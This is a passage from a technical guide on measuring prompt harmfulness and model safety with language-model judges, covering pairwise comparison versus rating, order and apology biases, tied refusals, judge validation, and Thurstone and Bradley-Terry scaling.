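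Language models are cheaper judges than people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 judge 2,303 pairs of responses, choosing the safer response or calling a tie. The prompts covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material. The models agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm. The annotators, unlike the models, had a detailed rubric, which may explain some of the disagreement. Larger models agreed with people more often but were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant features such as an added apology.

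A panel of judges can help if its members make different mistakes. The best panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried had three models, chosen partly because they had opposite biases. It was much steadier than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so three models from one developer make a less varied panel than three from different developers.

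### Which pairs

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. N prompts make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 200 prompts make 19,900, and showing each pair in both orders takes 39,800 judgments.

Most evaluators will judge only some of the possible pairs. Each comparison covers two prompts, so comparing each of 200 prompts 20 times takes 2,000 pairs, about a tenth of the total. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues used three sets of political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, with between 20 and 38 comparisons per text on average. The largest set has 3,499 texts and 38,348 pairs, out of more than six million possible. Doubling the number of pairs that a language model judged for one set barely changed the model's accuracy.

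With so few pairs, counting wins is no longer quite fair, because one prompt may have been compared with milder prompts than another was. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which win counts did about as well as a fitted Bradley-Terry model when every pair was available, and slightly worse when some were missing. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for this difference in opponents, as the next section explains.

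The pairs also have to link all the prompts, either directly or through other prompts. If the judge compares weapons prompts only with other weapons prompts and fraud prompts only with other fraud prompts, the data can't show which category is more harmful. Random pairing at 20 comparisons per prompt will almost certainly link them all.

The two responses in a response comparison must answer the same prompt, so the remaining choice is which models to pair. Anand compared each of 12 systems with one fixed reference model, which takes 12 comparisons per prompt. Comparing all 13 models with each other would take 78. A model that refuses everything would be a poor reference for a safety test, because no other model could beat it on harmful requests and any models that also refused would tie with it.

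Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to choose the next pair, usually by matching items that look close in strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one item has a 99% chance of winning, so the even match gives about 25 times as much information. But judges are also most likely to fall back on tone or presentation order when a pair is close.

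Adaptive pairing can also make a scale look more reliable than it is. This finding comes from educational assessment, where examiners compare pairs of student essays. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the examiners pick winners by tossing coins. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck. The procedure then matches them mostly with other early winners and seldom with early losers, so few comparisons can show that the gap between the two groups is accidental. The estimated positions stay spread out, and the usual reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the spread is real, comes out too high. Repeating the whole procedure with different judges and comparing the two scales would expose the problem. Keeping a set of randomly chosen pairs out of the adaptive procedure is a safeguard that takes less work.

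### Ties and order

Forcing judges to choose does little harm if they break ties at random. Over many judgments, two equal items will each win about half the time and so receive similar scores. But if judges always break ties the same way, for example in favour of the more polite text, the favoured item will score higher than it should.

Offering a tie as an option doesn't solve this, because language models seldom choose it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well, which they could confirm with code. Four open-weight judges, asked to compare only the formatting, called 2% to 7% of the pairs ties. When the same judges rated the responses one at a time, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs.

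The order of the two answers also matters. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The shift varied between systems and reached 25 points. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, so a fixed order could create or hide an improvement of that size. Of the papers in Anand's audit that included judged comparisons, only 15.9% reported controlling for order.

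Judges differ in whether they favour the first or second response they see. On the safety pairs of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, response order shifted win rates by 18 points towards the first response when Llama 3 70B was the judge, and by 29 points towards the second with Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator therefore can't use the bias measured in one judge to correct another's results.

The simplest remedy for order bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the verdicts. If the judge always picks the first response, each item then gets half a win. Randomising the order needs half as many judgements, but the bias then cancels only on average over many pairs and adds noise to each item's position on the scale.

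### Comparisons against ratings

Ratings from a single judge have a weakness that more data can't remove. A judge may have a soft spot for one system's style, and since that affects all of the system's answers, averaging over more prompts leaves it in place. Anand measured the size of this effect in a study of 350,000 judgments, most of them ratings from 0 to 5 by nine language models. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, the reliability of the scores approaches

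σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems that the judges have in common, and σ_sj² is the variance that comes from individual judges favouring particular systems. If the two are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, although researchers often want at least 0.8.

With all nine judges, the ceilings for ratings ran from 0.60 to 0.79 on four sets of general-purpose prompts. Those judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and with only the six current models, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. On one benchmark, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own template, a 1–10 scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling, from 0.62 to 0.80.

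For comparisons, the two variances were 0.0801 and 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986. This part of the study was small, with four judges and 11 systems in the final analysis. The 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1. When Anand left out the oldest models, the lower bound fell to 0.824, below the ceilings that current judges reached with ratings on three of the four sets. Comparisons are probably more reliable than ratings, but by much less than the gap between 0.986 and 0.60 suggests.

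Reliability in this sense also doesn't measure whether the judges are right. If every judge likes a confident tone, they will agree with one another, and the formula will count this shared preference as a real difference between systems. A method can therefore have a very high ceiling even if its judges are easy to fool.

Tripathi and colleagues found that judges are easier to fool when they compare answers than when they rate them separately. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and about 9% when they rated them separately. Some rewrites may have made the answers better, which nobody could verify for open-ended tasks, but the result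 also held on tasks where code could check which response was better. Those tasks set three formatting rules. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when that response broke only one or two of the rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of ratings.

Comparisons are also unstable when the items are nearly equal. Yagubyan chose 29 pairs of answers that the judges rated almost the same, at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, and had each judge compare every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs, and the median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The judges could declare a tie, so forced choice can't be the whole explanation. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the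 changes in verdict may reflect a preference for the first or second position. Having the judges choose their words with as little randomness as possible cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, and for the hardest pairs even 50 were not enough. Collecting that many votes per pair makes sense if the evaluator needs a verdict on each one. If the goal is to place items on a scale, a 28–22 split is already useful because it shows that the two items are close.

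Other results favour comparisons because ratings are coarse. One rating judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. On 7,000 pairs judged by both methods, comparisons recovered differences that the ties had hidden. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports earlier work in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.40 with difficulty, while its direct ratings had one of 0.18.

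Averaging the scores a model might give, weighted by their probabilities, however, produces finer ratings without any comparisons. Licht and colleagues asked language models to score political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Comparisons did better than the raw scores, which bunched up. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit, and these probabilities can be used to calculate a weighted score. If a model puts 20% on 5, 50% on 6 and 30% on 7, the weighted score is 6.1.

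With five worked examples in the prompt, these weighted scores ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did. For Qwen 2.5 72B, their rank correlations with a scale built from human judgments were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 on the three sets of texts, against 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for comparisons. But comparisons matched the spacing of the human scale more closely on two of the three sets, with root-mean-square errors of 0.16 and 0.19, against 0.20 and 0.29 for weighted scores. This favours comparisons for anyone who wants an interval scale, though the human scale itself came from comparisons, which may have biased the test. Weighted scores also require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

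These findings are compatible because a side-by-side comparison makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between two items, relevant or not. Anand's systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, so they differed greatly in quality, and the judges agreed about those differences. The pairs that Tripathi and colleagues matched for quality differed mainly in style, so the judges chose on style. Yagubyan's pairs differed little, and the verdicts were inconsistent. A coarse rating hides small differences, which helps when they are irrelevant but loses information when they are real. Averaging over probabilities restores some of that information while the judge still sees only one item.

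None of this evidence comes from refusals. A literature search found no study in which the same judges both compared and rated the same set of refusals or jailbreak responses. *HarmProfile* comes closest, but its models did not answer the same prompts. Any claim that one method is better for refusals therefore relies on research on political texts and general answer quality.

### When both models refuse

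When judges compare two safe models, they mostly see pairs of refusals, a problem that doesn't arise with political texts. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of 1,000 harmful prompts, and their failures are independent. On average, both will refuse 0.99 × 0.99 × 1,000 ≈ 980 prompts, exactly one will fail on about 20, and both will fail on 0.1. A judge who has to pick the safer response to each of those 980 prompts can only go by the refusals' tone, length or helpfulness.

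Even a mild preference for one model's tone can outweigh real failures in the results. In the example below, model A fails on 15 prompts and model B on 5 others. The judge always spots these failures, but when both models refuse, it picks model A's refusal 55% of the time, perhaps because model A is more apologetic.

| | A judged safer | B judged safer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse, forced choice | 539 | 441 | – |
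| Only one refuses | 5 | 15 | – |
| Total with forced choice | 544 | 456 | – |
| Total if two refusals tie | 5 | 15 | 980 |

Under forced choice, model A wins 54% of the comparisons even though it fails three times as often. More prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain.

A preference of this kind is realistic. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had judges compare each response with a copy that began with an added apology. The content was the same, so the right answer was always a tie, which the judges were allowed to give. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Command R Plus called nearly all the pairs ties, while the smaller Command R favoured the original by 49 points. The effect was weaker when the responses came from two different models, but adding an apology to all of one model's responses still shifted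 its win rate by up to 15 points, which would be enough to reverse the example above.

Judges rarely declare a tie on their own, so the evaluator can first have each response rated as harmful or harmless. Pairs with two harmless responses count as ties, and the judge compares only the rest. This first step reintroduces the false positives of ordinary ratings. If it wrongly flags 1% of refusals, about 19 of the 980 pairs with two refusals will still go to the judge, nearly as many as the 20 pairs that contain a real failure.

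Once two refusals count as a tie, though, comparisons add little. McNemar's test would use the same 15–5 split, which requires only a yes/no verdict on each response. Comparisons become informative again when failures differ in degree. If one model names a chemical and the other gives the full recipe, a graded question about how much practical help each response provides can separate them. Atil and colleagues did something similar when they let annotators give a 0 to any harmless response and rank the rest. But this requires prompts on which both models reveal something harmful, and two models that each fail 1% of the time share almost no such prompts.

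Harder prompts produce more pairs in which exactly one model fails. If jailbreaks raise each model's failure rate to 20% and failures are independent, then out of 1,000 prompts, both models refuse 640, exactly one fails on 320, and both fail on 40. In practice, failures probably cluster on the same prompts, so both models would fail on more than 40. Anand also recommends keeping the prompts on which systems differ most. In a pilot with 15 systems, this selection raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958, though the two sets of prompts also differed in size.

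Results on harder prompts support a narrower claim. A model that holds up better under jailbreaks may not be safer on plain requests. Prompts chosen to bring out differences between models also no longer resemble what users send, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Checking the judge

An evaluator can test a judge by mixing in some pairs whose answer is already known. Two prompts can differ in a single detail, such as asking for enough poison to kill a thousand people instead of one. For responses, the judge should always rate a full set of instructions as more harmful than a refusal. The test needs a reasonable number of these pairs, because a judge that gets all of 50 right could still have an error rate as high as 7%, based on the Wilson interval.

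The checks also need several kinds of harmless response, because a judge that rates refusals correctly can still mistake other harmless responses for harmful ones. Yang and colleagues collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones for each harmful prompt. The harmless ones included refusals, answers to unrelated harmful requests, repetitions of the prompt, and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. The researchers then tested whether rating judges scored every harmful response above the harmless ones. With each of four sets of instructions, GPT-4o rated all four harmful responses above the refusal for at least 94% of prompts. It did far worse on the empty promises, where its results ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect and a tie earns half. Even with the set of instructions that described such promises as harmless,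 GPT-4o gave them an average rating of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means harmful.

A crude measure of how many words a response shares with a known harmful answer got a higher overall score (0.82) than the best GPT-4o judge (0.75). This may be partly because a one-line promise shares few words with any answer. The result also shows that superficial features influence ratings, so the finding that style affects ratings less than it affects comparisons may not hold for jailbreak responses.

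Reworded duplicates test whether a judge responds to a request's meaning or its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, the same annotator's two harm ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. On four pairs where one prompt was clearly more harmful, annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. They rated every prompt separately, and some of these errors might disappear if they saw both prompts together. In a comparison study, an evaluator can pair each version of a duplicate with the same third prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

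Repeated pairs measure how much of the variation in verdicts is noise. Some repeats should keep the original order and some should reverse it, so that an order effect isn't mistaken for randomness. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, up to 5.7% of the judges' verdicts changed between runs even with randomness set as low as possible, although overall win rates moved by less than one point. Near-perfect agreement between repeats can also be a warning sign. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated ratings were identical because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored copies of earlier answers.

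A judge can pass every test of consistency and still be answering the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable. So would someone who takes "harmful" to mean "offensive". To catch this, some of the known-order pairs should match a more offensive item with a more harmful one, such as a crude insult with a polite request for help poisoning a reservoir.

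## Turning comparisons into positions on a scale

After the judging, the evaluator has counts of how often each prompt beat another. For example, prompt A might have beaten prompt B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B might have beaten C in 88 of 100. A statistical model converts these counts into positions on a scale. The first such models date from the 1920s, and one of their earliest uses was to measure how serious people considered different crimes.

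### Thurstone's scale of offences

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, a study of 266 students at the University of Chicago. He paired 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible ways, and the students underlined the more serious offence in each pair. They had to choose even if they were guessing. Thurstone was measuring how serious the students thought the offences were, and he accepted that they might be wrong about the actual consequences. A scale of prompt harmfulness (h) has the same limit, because it is based on which prompts judges believe would do more harm.

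Thurstone's method relies on the size of the majorities. He reasoned that if 90% of judges say crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% say B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C.

Vagrancy was the least serious offence, so Thurstone set the scale's zero there. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. Rape ranked highest, although 56% of the students judged homicide worse when comparing the two directly. This can happen because an offence's position depends on its comparisons with all the others. Here the conflict may be due to chance, since 56% of 266 students is only about two standard errors above half.

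### How disagreement becomes distance

To say how much further apart A and B are, Thurstone had to explain why judgments vary. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, he proposed that the same item doesn't make exactly the same impression every time. This argument also applies to prompts.

1. Prompt i has a fixed position h_i, but on a given occasion the judge perceives it at X_i = h_i + e_i. The noise e_i follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ_i.
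2. The judge perceives prompt j with noise too, and picks i whenever X_i − X_j is greater than zero.
3. The difference between the two perceived positions is also normal. Its mean is h_i − h_j, and its variance is σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j, where r is the correlation between the two noises.
4. The probability that i wins is the share of this distribution above zero:

P(i beats j) = Φ((h_i − h_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j)).

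Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Solving for the distance gives what Thurstone called the law of comparative judgment:

h_i − h_j = x_ij · √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j),

where x_ij is the value at which Φ equals the observed share of wins.

Thurstone checked his scale of offences with a version of this formula that sets r to zero. Seduction, then a criminal offence, was at 2.273 with a noise of 0.438, and forgery was at 1.562 with a noise of 0.613. The distance between them is 0.711 and the combined noise is √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753, so the formula predicts that Φ(0.711/0.753), or 83%, of the students would call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. Some of the other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

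The fit is good, but the predictions came from the same answers as the scale. The fit also depended on estimating each offence's noise separately. If every offence had equal noise, the same positions would have predicted only 76% for seduction over forgery.

The general formula has too many unknowns to use as it stands. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed percentages. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone therefore listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the noises are uncorrelated and equally large for all items. The formula then shrinks to

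h_i − h_j = √2 · σ · x_ij.

If √2·σ is the unit, the distance is x_ij. Most people mean this version when they refer to the Thurstone model, but Thurstone recommended it only for rough measurement and warned against assuming equal noise without testing for it.

Unequal noise can distort the distances badly. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of the 1927 papers, contains an example with three items. B's noise is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. The distance from B to C is also 1.5 times the distance from A to B. Yet judges would prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, so Case V would make the two distances equal. Prompts could easily differ in noise too. A vague request for help "getting back at" someone might be read as planning a prank or an assault, while a request for a particular poison is less ambiguous.

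The noise also depends on the judge. Each of Thurstone's students saw each pair once, so the noise in his data was mostly disagreement between people. He called this a weak point, because the argument works best for one person who judges the same pair many times. When a single language model judges each pair repeatedly, the noise is the model's own inconsistency, which an evaluator can nearly remove by reducing the randomness in its output. Repeating a pair then adds no information. Distances must come from inconsistencies between pairs, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so verdicts that form a perfect order give no distances.

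### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_i − h_j))).

The log-odds that i beats j are then h_i − h_j. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it in the 1920s to rate chess players.

An equivalent version gives each item a positive "worth" π_i, where h_i = ln π_i, and the probability that i beats j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). An item with three times the worth of another beats it three times in four. Adding distances on the h scale along a chain of items is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

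The noise behind the Bradley-Terry model is slightly lopsided. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a derivation from the 1960s in which an impression consists of many small reactions. If the judge averages them, the noise is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If only the strongest reaction counts, the noise typically follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The second case might better describe a judge who reacts to the most alarming detail in a prompt, but few evaluators choose the model for that reason. Its main attractions are that it is easy to compute and that its distances are log-odds.

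### Three prompts by hand

In the example at the start of this section, A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 88%. Suppose the judge never compares A with C.

Under Bradley-Terry, the distance from B to A is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 and the distance from C to B is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. If C is at 0, B is at 1.99 and A is at 2.99. The unrounded distances add up to 2.987, so the predicted probability that A beats C is 1/(1 + exp(−2.987)) = 95.2%. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer: 2.70 × 7.33 = 19.8, and 19.8/20.8 = 95.2%.

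In the Thurstone model with equal noise, 73% corresponds to a distance of 0.613 and 88% to a distance of 1.175. These add up to 1.788, and Φ(1.788) is 96.3%.

The raw distances differ because the models use different units, so each distance is more informative as a multiple of the 73% distance.

| Share of wins | Bradley-Terry distance | Thurstone distance | Bradley-Terry, as a multiple of the 73% distance | Thurstone, as a multiple of the 73% distance |
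|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two models give nearly the same predictions up to about 90%. Even if the evaluator knew the 73% and the 88% exactly, they would need about 2,700 comparisons of A with C for an 80% chance of telling 95.2% from 96.3%. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, and Hamilton and colleagues both report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

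The choice matters more for lopsided pairs. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% preference adds 2.3 times the distance of a 73% preference under Bradley-Terry, but about 1.2 times under Thurstone. Harm comparisons can produce many lopsided pairs, because nearly everyone agrees that some requests are worse than others. When Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and army personnel compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession, so many pairs were nearly unanimous that Trynes needed a special version of Case V for incomplete data. An evaluator can reduce the problem by including prompts of intermediate harmfulness, which connect the extremes through closer comparisons.

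The choice also matters because the noise in two judgments can be correlated. Suppose two prompts ask for the same poison, one for a slightly larger dose. A judge who is in a severe mood, or who overestimates the poison, will see both as worse than usual, and the shared error cancels when the judge compares them. If the noise for each prompt has a standard deviation of 1 and their true distance is 0.5, the more harmful prompt is judged worse 64% of the time with uncorrelated noise but 87% of the time with a correlation of 0.9. Under Case V, 87% corresponds to a distance of 1.58, over three times too large. Bradley-Terry also overestimates the distance, because its standard form lacks the correlation term that Thurstone's general formula includes.

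*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) adds correlations of this kind to the Bradley-Terry model, but they can't be fully estimated from comparisons alone. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example with three items whose noise variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, where the noise is correlated in two of the three pairs. The variance of every difference is still 2, as it would be for three independent items with a variance of 1, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases.

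### Fitting the positions

With more than three prompts, there are usually several routes between any two of them, and because of chance the routes give slightly different distances. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the positions under which the observed verdicts are most probable. If i beat j in w_ij of n_ij comparisons, and p_ij is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula, the likelihood is the product over all pairs of

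p_ij^(w_ij) · (1 − p_ij)^(n_ij − w_ij),

apart from a constant factor. Ordinary software for logistic regression can maximise it. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models by their answers to scientific questions, codes each comparison as a row with +1 for the item shown first, −1 for the item shown second and 0 for all the others. Adding an intercept to this regression measures the average advantage of being shown first, much as sports statisticians measure home advantage. It doesn't capture an order effect that varies from item to item, as Anand found with language-model judges.

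At the best fit, every prompt's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This adjusts for opponents, because a prompt that won 12 of 20 comparisons with very harmful prompts needs a higher position to match that total than one that won 12 of 20 with mild ones.

The fitted model can also estimate results for pairs that nobody compared. Bradley describes a taste test of four versions of a product in which tasters never compared the third with the fourth, but made 232 comparisons of those two with the first two versions. From these and 140 comparisons between the first two, the model estimated that the third version would beat the fourth 62% of the time.

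Three conditions have to hold before the positions can be interpreted. The first is a fixed origin. Adding 5 to every position leaves all the differences unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. Thurstone set his least serious offence to zero, and another common choice is to make the positions sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) recommends the second option because it minimises the total variance of the estimated positions. The choice doesn't affect the estimated distance between two prompts or its standard error.

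Because the scale has no origin, it also can't show whether prompts are harmful in absolute terms. A set of mostly harmless prompts and a set of mostly catastrophic ones could produce identical scales. Cattelan points out that two people can likewise express exactly the same preferences even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

Comparisons must also connect all the prompts, as the previous section explained, but finite estimates require a stricter condition, which Hamilton and colleagues take from a 1957 paper by Ford. No matter how the evaluator divides the prompts into two groups, at least one prompt in each group must have beaten a prompt in the other. If every weapons prompt beat every fraud prompt, the comparisons would connect the two groups, but the likelihood would keep rising as their estimated positions moved further apart. In the simplest case, a single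 prompt wins all its comparisons, and its estimated position is infinite.

Analysts handle this with a penalty that pulls extreme positions back towards the rest. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which deals with ranking language models, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared positions from the logarithm of the likelihood. Suppose there are only two prompts and one wins all 20 comparisons. This penalty puts them 5.8 units apart, while adding half a win to each side instead puts them 3.7 units apart. Analysts can tell from the data only that the distance is large, and the exact figure depends on the method they choose. Evaluators should be wary of any claim about how far the worst prompt is from the second worst, and should check whether a different penalty changes the answer.

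A common way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for both sides. Cattelan compares this with a model that estimates the probability of a tie directly, using data from 303 students in Vienna who chose between six universities. Both methods gave the same ranking, and the positions hardly changed. But only about a tenth of the students' answers were ties, while comparisons between safe models almost always end in a tie.

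In the previous section's example, both models refused 980 of 1,000 prompts. Model B was safer on 15 of the other 20, and model A on 5. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives B 505 wins and A 495, a distance of 0.02. Dropping the ties gives 15 wins to 5, a distance of 1.10. The first figure reflects how often B would win on prompts like these, and it shrinks towards zero if the evaluator adds easy prompts that both models refuse. The second reflects only the prompts on which the models differed. Readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret either figure.

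### How precise a distance is

For a pair of prompts with n independent comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds distance is approximately

1 / √(n·p·(1 − p)).

With 100 comparisons and a 73% win rate, the standard error of the distance is 1/√19.7 ≈ 0.23. The 95% interval around the distance of 0.99 is about 0.55 to 1.44, which corresponds to win rates between 63% and 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

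Lopsided pairs give less precise estimates. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.31 when one side wins 88% of them and 1.0 when it wins 99%. Thurstone recommended giving extreme percentages less weight for this reason, and maximum likelihood does so automatically.

Errors accumulate along a chain of comparisons. If A–B and B–C each have 100 comparisons, the standard error for A–C is √(0.23² + 0.31²) = 0.38. The predicted share of wins for A over C could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, a range much wider than the gap between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone predictions. Comparing A with C directly, or linking them through more prompts, would narrow the range.

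These calculations assume independent verdicts. A hundred verdicts from one language model on one pair can show precisely how that model judges the pair, but they are weak evidence of how other judges would decide. To draw conclusions about judges in general, an evaluator has to use several and include the differences between them in the standard error.

### Why Chatbot Arena replaced its Elo updates

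The best-known ratings of language models come from comparisons of this kind. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, used chess's Elo rating system until December 2023. Elo predicts win rates with the same curve as Bradley-Terry, but updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K sets how fast ratings can change.

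The order of the games therefore affects the result. Suppose two models start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. The first winner gains 16 points, which makes it a slight favourite for the second game. When it loses that game, it drops 17.5 points, so the models finish at about 1498.5 and 1501.5. Reversing the order of the games would put the other model ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit uses both games at once and rates the models as equal.

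Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but LMSYS decided that this reasoning didn't suit language models. Most models don't change after release, and LMSYS had a record of every vote, so it could fit all the data together. A large K had made the ratings jump around, while a small K would have slowed the rise of new models. LMSYS had stabilised the ratings by averaging over 1,000 random orders of the votes, but the resulting confidence intervals were too wide.

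The switch to Bradley-Terry hardly changed the average ratings or the ranking, but it improved the confidence intervals, which now reflected how many votes each model had received. Because the new method assumes that models don't change, LMSYS also began to list different versions of a commercial model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Arena ratings still use Elo units, in which one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so the 49-point gap means the March version would beat the June version 57% of the time.

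*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates standard errors that remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. These standard errors don't make the distances between positions meaningful, though. If the formula is wrong, the fitted positions are only its closest approximation to the actual win rates, and they can change with the mix of pairs compared.

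Elo updates still make sense when strengths change or when results arrive one at a time. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found that when each player had few games, Elo often predicted the next result better than more flexible systems, even where the games did not follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the harmfulness of a fixed set of prompts doesn't change between comparisons, so an evaluator has little reason to let the order of the judgments affect the scale.

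### What makes it an interval scale

Both models assume that the probability of one prompt beating another depends only on the difference between their positions. A Bradley-Terry difference of 0.99 gives the higher prompt a 73% chance of winning, whether the prompts concern petty theft or mass poisoning. An evaluator can shift all the positions by the same amount, or multiply them all by the same number and adjust the curve that converts differences into probabilities to match, without changing the predictions. Stretching only one part of the scale would change them. The positions therefore form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

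The scale's unit is the judge's own noise, which Thurstone called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. If a judge became twice as noisy without changing its average view of any prompt, every distance would halve, and a 73% majority would fall to 62%. Thurstone expected practice to lengthen distances, because it would make people more consistent without making a bright light seem any brighter. An update to a language-model judge can therefore change the unit even if the prompts stay in the same order.

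Using worths instead of positions doesn't solve the problem of the arbitrary zero. In the three-prompt example, A has 2.7 times the worth of B, but this only means that A beats B 2.7 times as often as B beats A, not that A would do 2.7 times as much harm.

A more basic objection is that the equal spacing comes from the model, not the data. Thurstone largely conceded this. He wrote that the scale "is at best an artificial construct", and he defined it as the spacing that makes a judge's noise normal. He added that experiments can check the definition's consequences, because the distance between two items should be the same whichever third item the judge compares them with. In the example, if A beat C only 80% of the time, no choice of positions would fit all three percentages. A later section covers tests of this kind, which can show that the assumption is false.

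Passing such a test would not prove that the spacing is right. In one derivation that Hamilton and colleagues collect, the judge perceives each item as a positive amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean π_i, so greater harm also comes with more noise. This gives exactly the same win probabilities as the usual Bradley-Terry model, but the natural scale is π rather than its logarithm. If C has a worth of 1, then B has 7.3 and A has 19.8. The step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B on the π scale (12.5 against 6.3) but smaller on the log-odds scale (0.99 against 1.99). Because both accounts predict the same win probabilities, no paired comparison could show which step is really larger.

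An evaluator can still defend the narrower claim that if two pairs of prompts are the same distance apart on the scale, this judge can tell the prompts in each pair apart equally well. Equal distances don't necessarily represent equal differences in harm. Suppose a judge distinguishes a plan to kill one person from a plan to kill 100 as reliably as it distinguishes a plan to kill 100 from a plan to kill 10,000. The scale would show two equal steps, although the first adds 99 deaths and the second adds 9,900.

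## Putting models and prompts on one scale

Judges can place prompts on a harmfulness scale without any model answering them, so that scale contains no information about how models behave. The model-prompt contest, which a model wins by refusing, applies the same mathematics to behaviour. In the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests, the probability of a refusal is

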